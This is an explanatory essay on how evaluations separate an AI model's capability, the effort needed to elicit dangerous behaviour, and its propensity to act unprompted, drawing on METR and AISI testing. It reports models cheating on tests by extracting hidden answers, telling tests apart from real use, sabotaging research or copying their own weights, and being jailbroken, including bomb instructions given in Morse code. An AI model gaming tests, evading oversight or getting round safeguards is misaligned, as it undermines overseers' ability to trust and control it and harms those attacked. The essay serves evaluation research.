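# Capability, elicitation difficulty and propensity in evaluations of dangerous AI behaviour

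## The three questions an evaluation of a dangerous behaviour can answer

An evaluation of a dangerous AI behaviour tests whether, and under what conditions, an AI system does something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or explaining how to produce a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before releasing a system, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. The results help developers decide whether to release the system, and with what protections.

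Testers can ask three questions about the same behaviour. The first is about capability, which is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it as well as possible for the task. The second is about elicitation difficulty, which is the least effort, in hours, queries, money, computation or skill, needed to produce the behaviour at a stated success rate. The third is about propensity, which is how likely the system is to show the behaviour over a range of realistic situations in which nobody is trying to produce it.

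An invented example shows that models can match on one question and differ on another. Suppose that testers give four models the same harmful cyber task, breaking into a simulated company network and copying out the customer records. With the best elicitation the testers can manage, model A succeeds in 5% of attempts and models B, C and D each succeed in 80%. The testers then turn to the versions that the public will use, which refuse such requests at first. An expert needs 40 hours to get B to help, and ten minutes to get C or D to help. Finally, the testers estimate how often the models carry out such an attack in ordinary sessions, with no one asking for it. They estimate about once in ten million sessions for B and C, and once in a thousand for D.

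| Invented model | Success under the best elicitation | Expert time to get the attack | Unprompted attacks in ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | no amount of time reaches 80% | no estimate |
| B | 80% | 40 hours | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| C | 80% | 10 minutes | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| D | 80% | 10 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

No single column distinguishes all of these models. Capability alone does not separate B, C and D, expert time alone does not separate C from D, and the rate of unprompted attacks alone does not separate B from C. The differences that a single column misses are large. If each model served ten million ordinary sessions a day, B and C would each carry out about one unprompted attack a day, and D would carry out about ten thousand. A criminal could get C to carry out an attack in an evening, whereas with B he would need a full working week and more expertise than he may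 have.

Even A might well match C if the testers measured the time until the model stopped refusing, rather than the time until it produced a working attack, because a model can agree to help and then help badly. Combining the columns into one score would also be a mistake, because C and D call for different remedies. C is dangerous mainly because of what people can do with it, while D is dangerous even when its users mean no harm.

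### Models, systems and safeguards

A to D are models, but the public rarely uses a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, a program that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The same model can be available through a heavily guarded public website and through a plain programming interface, and it may be much easier to misuse through one than the other.

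A language model writes by sampling: at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one, usually with some randomness. The same request can therefore lead to a refusal on one occasion and a full answer on the next. For this reason testers report rates, which mean little without the number of tries. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of independent samples, a tester who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing one, but asking a hundred times raises the chance of seeing at least one to 63%.

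Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour. The easiest method is to write a prompt, the text or other input that a person gives the model. Testers can also supply tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. They can sample many answers and keep the best one, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. When testers do too little elicitation, the result understates what the model can do. This is called under-elicitation, and testers cannot detect it from the score alone.

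Developers use safeguards to make dangerous behaviour harder to elicit. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, filters scan the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous, and account checks restrict who may use the system. Red-teamers search for ways round these safeguards. A prompt that gets round them is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works for most requests of a given kind.

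A refusal doesn't show whether a model can do a task, so testers who want to measure ability often use a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to comply with requests, without refusal training. In the invented example, the 80% for B would come from such a version. A tester with only the public version and a single afternoon would have recorded B as failing the task, and might have mistaken it for a model like A.

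The harm can also be either misuse, in which a person causes it with the system's help, or model-initiated, in which the system takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists among the possible results of model-initiated harm the sabotage of AI research and the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It separates such misbehaviour from bugs and capability failures, in which the model does not intentionally pursue goals contrary to the developer's. Intention is hard to establish from a log of actions, so the figure of once in a thousand for D counts all harmful actions, intentional or not. Elicitation difficulty matters mainly for misuse and propensity mainly for model-initiated harm, while capability limits how severe either can be.

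### From two categories to three

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capability from propensity, a division that later work has taken up. The paper recommends that developers test for both, and it focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous capability evaluations test for skills that could cause such harm. The paper lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its local environment and keep itself running elsewhere. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to use its skills harmfully. Very few tests at the time addressed harm on this scale. One exception was the work of ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation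 before their wider release.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against human intentions. If the cyber task in the example were serious enough, this rule would cover B, C and D, and their developers would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the models behave as intended. They expected this assurance to be the hardest to get from tests, because a model has to behave well across a wide range of settings. For example, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

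This scheme has no separate category for the effort needed to elicit a behaviour, but effort comes up in two places. The list of things an alignment evaluation should check includes resistance to malicious users, alongside power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. The paper's description of a good set of capability tests also includes using prompt engineering or fine-tuning to bring out latent capabilities. The reason given is that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance.

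Elicitation effort doesn't get its own number whether it is placed under alignment or capability. Under alignment, resistance is treated as a trait of the model, and C would do worse than B even though the two are equally unlikely to attack anyone unasked. Under capability, the effort is treated as work that testers have to finish before they can start measuring, so nobody reports it as a result.

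Earlier red-teaming research came closer to measuring how hard it is to elicit a dangerous behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gathered 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer training, became harder to red-team as they grew. The other types showed a flat trend. These results compare difficulty across models but do not measure how much effort an attacker would need.

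*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of filters against universal jailbreaks, has "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its subtitle. The team had to estimate the total from server logs by counting the blocks of time in which participants were active. It chose the block length to fit the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, and arrived at an interval of 3,241 to 7,417 hours. Even a precise total would measure the combined effort of all participants, which can be far more than the least effort that succeeds.

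The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the time an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards as a separate result. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the expert time required differed. For biological misuse, it rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

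In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported that scores on capability benchmarks correlate only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Differences in capability statistically account for about a tenth of the differences in resistance. If that holds generally, evaluators cannot infer elicitation difficulty from a capability score. Even a single model may need more than one figure for elicitation difficulty. Davies described one that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) now ranks models by how many universal jailbreaks testers found and how cheaply they could find one.

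Propensity has been a category of evaluation since 2023, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) still describes evaluation as mainly about capabilities. The researchers built benchmarks for four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in how well the systems did their tasks. None of the four is dangerous in itself, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about harmful behaviour, but it gives reason not to assume that B, C and D will behave alike because they are equally able.

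*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) applies the distinction between capability and propensity to harm. It defines having a capability as, roughly, usually succeeding if one tries, and gives the example of a model that may know how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon and yet refrain. The example is fair, but the two-way division leaves out how much effort it takes to get the model to comply. A model that declines a plain request may comply after ten minutes of rephrasing or hold out for a week, and "refrains" describes both cases equally well.

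Tests of all these kinds are better at finding a behaviour than at excluding it, because a test that fails to produce the behaviour may mean only that nobody tried the right method, whereas one that produces it shows that the system can do it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a meeting on research priorities attended by more than 100 participants from eleven countries in April 2025, calls it necessary to assess a system's propensities as well as its capabilities in order to judge how likely harm is. It notes that some capabilities "may be difficult to elicit in lab settings" and concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It cites a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after the system's release. The system already had the capability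 before release, and eliciting it took almost no work once someone knew the trick.

This has not become easier since. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

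## How capability, elicitation difficulty and propensity can be defined

It can be hard to decide whether a system is able to do a particular thing. A program that picks words at random will, given an astronomically long time, write working attack code, but nobody would say that it can write attack code. Conversely, a model that refuses every request for such code may still be able to write it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a definition meant to classify both kinds of case correctly.

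### Capability as success when the model tries

Their proposal adapts an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that a person who would do something if she tried is able to do it. On this account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Background conditions are whatever testers can vary around the model, such as the wording of the prompt or the sampling settings. Requiring reliability rules out the random program. Refusals don't count as failures, because a model that refuses isn't trying.

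The same condition excludes lucky successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the two numbers.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of will or effort, so Harding and Sharadin use a thin notion of trying. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. Their behavioural test is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer from 57 to 58, and asking for "the sum of" the numbers instead of using a plus sign should make no difference. The model that has instructions to answer 57 fails the first half of the test. Evaluators discard the outputs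 that fail and calculate the success rate on the rest. If they have to discard most of the outputs, the rest are weak evidence.

The test works better for arithmetic than for dangerous behaviour. A model that deliberately wrote subtly broken attack code would probably pass, since its code would still vary with the target and stay the same when the prompt was reworded. Harding and Sharadin accept that a behavioural test cannot distinguish between processes that produce similar behaviour, and suggest that evaluators may have to examine a model's internal computations.

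The definition splits a model's success rate into the chance that it tries and the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Leaving aside lucky successes, the success rate is the product of the two. A model that tries in 10% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those scores 8%, the same as a model that always tries and succeeds 8% of the time. Harding and Sharadin use this split to explain what different elicitation methods do. Putting solved examples in the prompt can get the model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason in steps makes it succeed more often when it does. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the model try harmful tasks less often but mostly doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries. They recommend reporting a model's propensity to try when people care how often it will do something in practice.

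A model with perfect refusal training would be a problem for this account. If no prompt could get it to try, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say it has an ability that nobody could bring out. Harding and Sharadin concede the difficulty and point to a revised definition, drawn from the literature on human ability, in which a model has a capability if some action practically available to it would lead to the behaviour. They measure availability by the probability that the model gives to outputs that amount to the action. Under this definition, perfect refusal training would remove the capability. The case remains hypothetical, as AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

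### Behaviour as a function of the situation

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, put capability and propensity into a single form. They treat both as dispositions, properties that show themselves only under certain conditions. A wine glass standing on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. For an AI system they write

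p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the context π and the properties θ of the system. To measure a disposition, evaluators hold the system fixed, vary the context and record how the probability changes.

Capabilities and propensities differ in which features of the context change the probability of a behaviour. A capability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in a cyberattack or the specialist knowledge it requires. A propensity varies with incentives, which are features that make the system more or less inclined to act, such as signs of monitoring or a prompt that presents the harm as justified. A measurement of arithmetic ability would then be a curve showing how success falls as problems involve longer numbers and more steps. A measurement of a propensity might show how the frequency with which a model gives forbidden advice changes as the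 user's plea becomes more urgent.

The second curve does not have to rise or fall steadily, because a tendency can be too weak or too strong. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since published scoring guides for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, with the ranges in which each propensity suits a task.

Voudouris and colleagues criticise most current testing on this basis. If a model solves 62.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems, that score doesn't show what makes the model fail. They compare this kind of scoring to dipping eight mismatched indicators into a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands, and announcing a temperature of 62.5% because five of them react. The figure would rise if the tea were hotter, but it would also change if the indicators were different.

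They also object to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of test items and the ability of systems from which items each system passes or fails. Without an independent theory of the task, calling an item "difficult" means only that many systems failed it, and a system's estimated ability can change when other systems are added to the comparison.

One objection to red-teaming is that it samples only a tiny region of contexts, chosen to provoke the model, so it cannot show whether the behaviour would also appear in many ordinary situations. This objection holds if someone treats a red-teaming result as a measure of propensity. It is weaker if the aim is to measure how hard the behaviour is to elicit, because an attacker also searches for the few contexts that work, and the developer needs to know how much effort that search takes.

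The dispositional account doesn't treat elicitation difficulty separately. It counts a user's persuasive framing as an incentive, so resistance to persuasion becomes part of propensity. But a framing that took an expert a week to find is evidence about what determined attackers could elicit, while one that appears in everyday requests is evidence about ordinary use.

The programme is also not close to being carried out. Voudouris and colleagues say that no mature theory yet identifies which features of a context matter for a behaviour such as deception. Where a test would be too dangerous to run, they propose extrapolating from harmless tasks with the same structure, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This extrapolation is only as reliable as the evidence that the two kinds of task share the features that matter.

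The account given by Voudouris and colleagues also helps distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating the product built on it. A fragile glass in a protective box remains fragile, but the glass and box together are harder to break. Similarly, a model may be able to produce harmful text that the product does not deliver because a filter blocks it. Harding and Sharadin likewise conclude that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that particular deployment. A hard enough shake can still break the glass inside its box, so Voudouris and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations study the model as well as the product. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should record to identify what they tested, including the model's version, the means of access, the tools and any limit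 on queries.

Among the invented models A to D, the 80% for B came from a helpful-only version and the 40 hours came from the public version. Putting both figures in one row is reasonable only if refusal training has left the underlying ability intact.

### Adding effort to the picture

Harding and Sharadin say little about elicitation difficulty. They observe that a capability can become harder to elicit after training on human feedback, and suggest in a footnote that the computation needed to elicit a capability by fine-tuning might serve as a proxy for the difficulty. A curve can show how elicitation difficulty relates to the other two quantities. The notation for this curve is a synthesis that does not appear in any of the works discussed here.

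Let R(c) be the best success rate that anyone can reach by spending effort c on getting behaviour v from a fixed system. In the terms of the dispositional account, spending effort means searching through contexts, so

R(c) = max p(v | π, θ), taken over the contexts π that a searcher can find with effort c or less.

More effort never takes away a context that the searcher has already found, so R never falls as c grows. It cannot exceed 100% either, so it must approach a plateau. The three quantities are then:

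- Capability is the height of the plateau.
- Elicitation difficulty at a threshold t is the smallest c for which R(c) is at least t.
- Propensity is the average of p(v | π, θ) over the deployment distribution, the mix of users, requests, tools and settings that the system meets in actual use, leaving out cases in which someone is working to produce the behaviour.

Model A's curve rises to 5% and stays there. The curves of C and D reach 80% within ten minutes and then stay flat, while B's takes 40 hours to reach 80%. C and D could have identical curves, because the curves do not show the rate of unprompted attacks, which is ten thousand times higher for D.

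The example doesn't specify how B's success rate changes before the fortieth hour. It might stay near zero until the expert finds a jailbreak and then jump, or it might rise steadily. If it rises steadily, an attacker who would accept a 20% success rate would need much less than 40 hours, so a figure for elicitation difficulty means little unless the threshold success rate is also given.

The definition also needs to specify whether success is measured per attempt or over a series of attempts. If A succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, 32 attempts give about an 81% chance of at least one success. The rate per attempt may be the better measure for a network intrusion, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The rate over a series matters more for a task that an attacker can repeat privately without penalty for failure.

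### Where the definitions come under strain

Propensity can be higher or lower than R(0), the left-hand end of the curve, which is the best result available without effort, for instance by typing a plain request. A model that carries out an attack on 60% of plain requests has an R(0) of at least 60%, yet it may never attack anyone in a million sessions in which nobody asks. Another model might refuse every plain request yet do harm in the middle of a long task inside a company's systems, a situation that a tester would need days to build. Propensity cannot exceed the plateau, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, but this holds only if the search covers the situations that arise in deployment. The plateau that testers measure may also be lower than the true one.

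*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress post from early 2024, suggests measuring propensity by the effort needed to elicit a behaviour, because less effort would indicate a stronger innate tendency. Easy elicitation and strong propensity may often occur together, but C and D show that they don't always.

Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it changes θ, which the definition of R holds fixed. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, since they think tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new one from its weights. They allow that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Without some limit on training, the search could end in what is effectively a different model, and the plateau would be weak evidence about the one under test. A curve that includes fine-tuning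 therefore needs a stated limit on data and computation.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference between revealing an ability and teaching one. They point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before any training. Their measure is based on how surprised the model is by each correct answer, in bits, just before it learns from that answer:

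EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*).

In the sum over the n training examples, ℓ is the number of bits that the model, just before training on example i, needs to encode the correct answer yᵢ given the input xᵢ. The last term subtracts the number of bits that the final model θ* would need for n new examples of the same kind. The difference is the information that the model has learned from the data and can use on new examples.

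Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per answer. If the first answers almost perfectly after 20 examples, it has absorbed about 20 bits. If the second improves at a steady rate over 10,000 examples until it is also almost perfect, it has absorbed about 5,000 bits. The first pattern suggests that training elicited a capability the model already had, which people with few resources could also do. The second suggests that training taught the model a new capability, which is a higher and more predictable barrier for an attacker.

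The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, but a low figure doesn't always show that training elicited an existing capability rather than taught a new one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that even GPT-2, a weak early model, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. A skill that simple would presumably take few bits to teach. By contrast, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that base models have already learned strong capabilities and that later training adds little, in which case most fine-tuning would count as elicitation. For someone planning to misuse a model whose weights are public, the distinction matters only because it affects the cost.

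Elicitation difficulty also depends on who is searching. "The best success rate that anyone can reach" includes the rate reached by someone who already knows a working jailbreak and needs only the time it takes to paste it in. The curve should therefore specify the searcher's skills and starting knowledge. B's 40 hours is the time needed by an expert who begins without a jailbreak. If he publishes the one he finds, the difficulty for everyone else may drop to minutes, even though the model has not changed.

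Voudouris and colleagues make a related criticism of uplift tests, in which people attempt something dangerous with an AI system's help. They argue that the outcome depends more on the people than on the system, because teams differ in size, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks. This is a serious flaw if the test is meant to measure the system alone. But elicitation difficulty describes a model and a searcher together, so it is meant to vary with the searcher. Evaluators can account for this by choosing searchers who resemble the attackers they worry about.

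### Whether skill and propensity can be told apart

Some researchers doubt that anyone can draw a precise line between skill and propensity. One of them admits in the Redwood Research post to not knowing how to do it, and uses a practical definition instead. On this definition, a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code each month. As long as the bound holds, it does not matter whether a low score would reflect inability or disinclination.

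The post distinguishes two purposes for which this bound can require elicitation. The first is to stand in for a human adversary. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors may be larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists, so its best result should be at least as good as theirs. This amounts to reading R at a level of effort greater than the attackers can manage. The second is to bound what the model itself might do if something in its deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour. The human attackers' resources are irrelevant to this second bound, and outperforming the lone terrorists does not show how bad the model's own conduct could get.

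*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* defines propensities as relative priorities between kinds of behaviour, and observes that a capability test could be a special case in which the two kinds are success and failure. A propensity test sorts behaviour by something other than success. Many familiar measures mix capability and propensity. For example, a truthful model must be honest and must also know the truth, so its truthfulness score can rise as it learns more even if its honesty stays the same. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* similarly criticises propensity tests whose situations vary in difficulty.

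The distinction between demands and incentives helps with such cases, because evaluators can try to vary one while holding the other constant. But some features change both. A tight deadline, for example, makes an honest solution harder and a dishonest one more tempting. Voudouris and colleagues also allow that demands and incentives may not be the only sensible way to divide up a context, and mention deliberation time and tool availability as further dimensions. The definitions built on R(c) and the deployment average avoid part of the dispute, since they refer only to how often a behaviour occurs and how much effort it takes to elicit. Testers who find a low plateau still face the dispute when they have to decide whether more elicitation would raise it.

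Definitions also differ on whether motives matter. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which the post quotes, describes alignment tests as asking whether a model "wants" to do something. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* defines propensity by which actions a model prioritises, whatever its motivation. Propensities defined this way are easier to measure, because evaluators can count actions without a theory of what the model wants.

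Defining propensity as a rate also leaves out the cause of the harm. Two models might do harm once in a thousand sessions, one through carelessness and the other because the harm serves a goal it pursues. With broader access to computer systems, the second model's rate might rise far more than the first's. Evaluators who record how the rate changes with the incentives, as the dispositional account recommends, could detect some of that difference without establishing a motive.

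## Measuring what a model can do

Testers can't observe a model's best possible performance directly, and with the most serious harms they can't try the dangerous act either, such as having a model attack a working hospital network to see whether it can shut the network down. A capability evaluation therefore starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause the harm and how. Testers then build a proxy task, a safe exercise that resembles all or part of the dangerous one, and try to get the model's best performance on it. They score that performance and use the score to infer a limit on the harm the model could do.

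METR, an independent testing organisation that began as ARC Evals, published an example protocol for the whole procedure in 2024. The protocol's threat model is an AI system that carries out harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck, even if a person started it. METR warned that a model could score low on the protocol and still be dangerous as an adviser, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic.

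The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by the time a person would need for them. Level 0 holds jobs of one to four minutes, and the times quadruple with each level. Level 6 holds jobs of 64 to 256 hours, such as finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. Testers average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get a total L, and convert it into hours:

H = 4^L / 60.

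A model that succeeds in 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of attempts on the five lowest levels, and in none at higher levels, has an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. Testers then raise the figure to allow for later improvements and compare it with a threshold. METR offered only one threshold, which it called very conservative. It said a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in scale. METR said it could not yet defend a fuller mapping from scores to precautions, so it relied on judgement to link H to harm.

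### Whether the proxy task stands for the harm

A model that fails a proxy task could still be dangerous if it has another way to cause the harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumption that no other way exists among those they want developers to state and defend. They think it may be defensible for misuse, provided that the testers understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for a system acting on its own, which might take a route that no human would consider.

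Success at a proxy task can overstate what a model can do. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the model has to take over. AISI explains that these networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with initial access. A model that can't take over such a network would probably fail against a defended one, so failure is informative if the testers elicited the model's abilities well. Success doesn't show that the model could get past people who are watching for intruders.

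Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a sceptical argument about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. The argument is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The lack of a catastrophe is a reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of damage, but it is weak evidence about what either model can do, because damage also depends on a model's safeguards and on who wants to attack whom.

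Some common measures are poor proxies for danger because each covers only one stage of misuse. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, points out that a knowledge test overstates the risk from a model that knows hazardous facts but refuses to share them. A refusal rate can understate the risk, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions in the few it answers.

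### Getting the best performance out of the model

Once testers have a proxy task, they have to decide how much effort to put into improving the model's performance before they trust its score. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation, also from 2024, are an early attempt to answer this. They aim to measure what the model could do "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which may be well above what it does as delivered. METR gives three reasons for aiming at this. Someone who steals or downloads a model can fine-tune it. The many users of a widely used model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted a model so that it fails the specific tests while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to do undetected.

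Under the guidelines, testers should train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools. They should also give it a command line, room to reason in steps and a way to keep track of long tasks. They improve this setup on development tasks and take the final score on separate test tasks, so that the setup isn't tuned to the test. Then they read the failed runs and sort them by cause.

Some failures are spurious, meaning that a small, general fix would remove them. For example, the software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR includes ethical refusals in this group because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Testers correct spurious failures even on the final test by rerunning the task, patching the problem or counting the run as a success. Counting a refusal as a success may overstate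 the model's ability, but this is more cautious than understating it.

A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers try to fix such failures on the development tasks and count any that remain on the test against the model. Other failures have fixes that would help on one task and hurt on another. For example, checking every step may make a model run out of budget on a long task but help it succeed on a short one. Testers may either patch these failures or, after a reasonable attempt at a general fix, treat them as real.

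METR did not expect testers to try every method. It asked them to add a safety margin for gains that more elicitation or further training might bring, and to declare that they believed the margin was large enough. The size of the margin is partly a guess, because nobody has done the search it replaces. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

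### Current practice at METR and AISI

METR still follows much of this procedure. Its main measure is now the time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each test task. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and whether it earned any of its score by exploiting the test. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it still regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

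The scoring rule can affect a measurement more than the elicitation does. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this mainly on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, rather than on its own test.

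METR now also proposes that developers work with outsiders to assess what pre-release tests cannot, such as past incidents inside the company and whether its internal AI agents could do serious harm undetected.

AISI has focused on how much computation a test allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so those tests stopped before the plateau of the curve R(c).

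Newer models tended to score higher at large compute budgets, so a test that uses the same small budget every year can underestimate each generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against computation. They also warn that a flat curve depends on the test as well as the model, since different tools might have raised it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. An attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to find out. Testers imitating an attacker should therefore match the feedback the attacker would get as well as the attacker's budget.

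### How reliably a model must succeed

A claim that a model "can" do a task is incomplete without a success rate. METR fits a curve to the model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long.

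Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The right threshold depends on the threat model. If a plan has ten steps that must all work the first time, the threshold should be high, because a model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish the plan in about 11% of attempts.

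An average over many tasks doesn't show how much retrying would help. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker with the mixed tasks, but might never help with the tasks the agent always failed.

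Repeated attempts at a single long task measure capability more directly. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The testers had explicitly directed it to attack and given it network access, according to an AISI passage quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The result therefore concerns capability and is no evidence about whether the model would attack a network unasked.

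Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Going by the observed rates, only the newer version meets a standard of 50% success, but both versions meet a standard of succeeding at least once. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before.

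### Whose best effort the testers have to match

How much elicitation is enough depends on whether testers are standing in for a human adversary or for the model's own worst behaviour in deployment. The Redwood Research post calls the first human-bounding elicitation and the second generalization-bounding elicitation. In both cases, testers replace the party they don't trust with a substitute at least as dangerous, either a red team in place of the attacker or a version of the model built to behave as badly as the original might in deployment.

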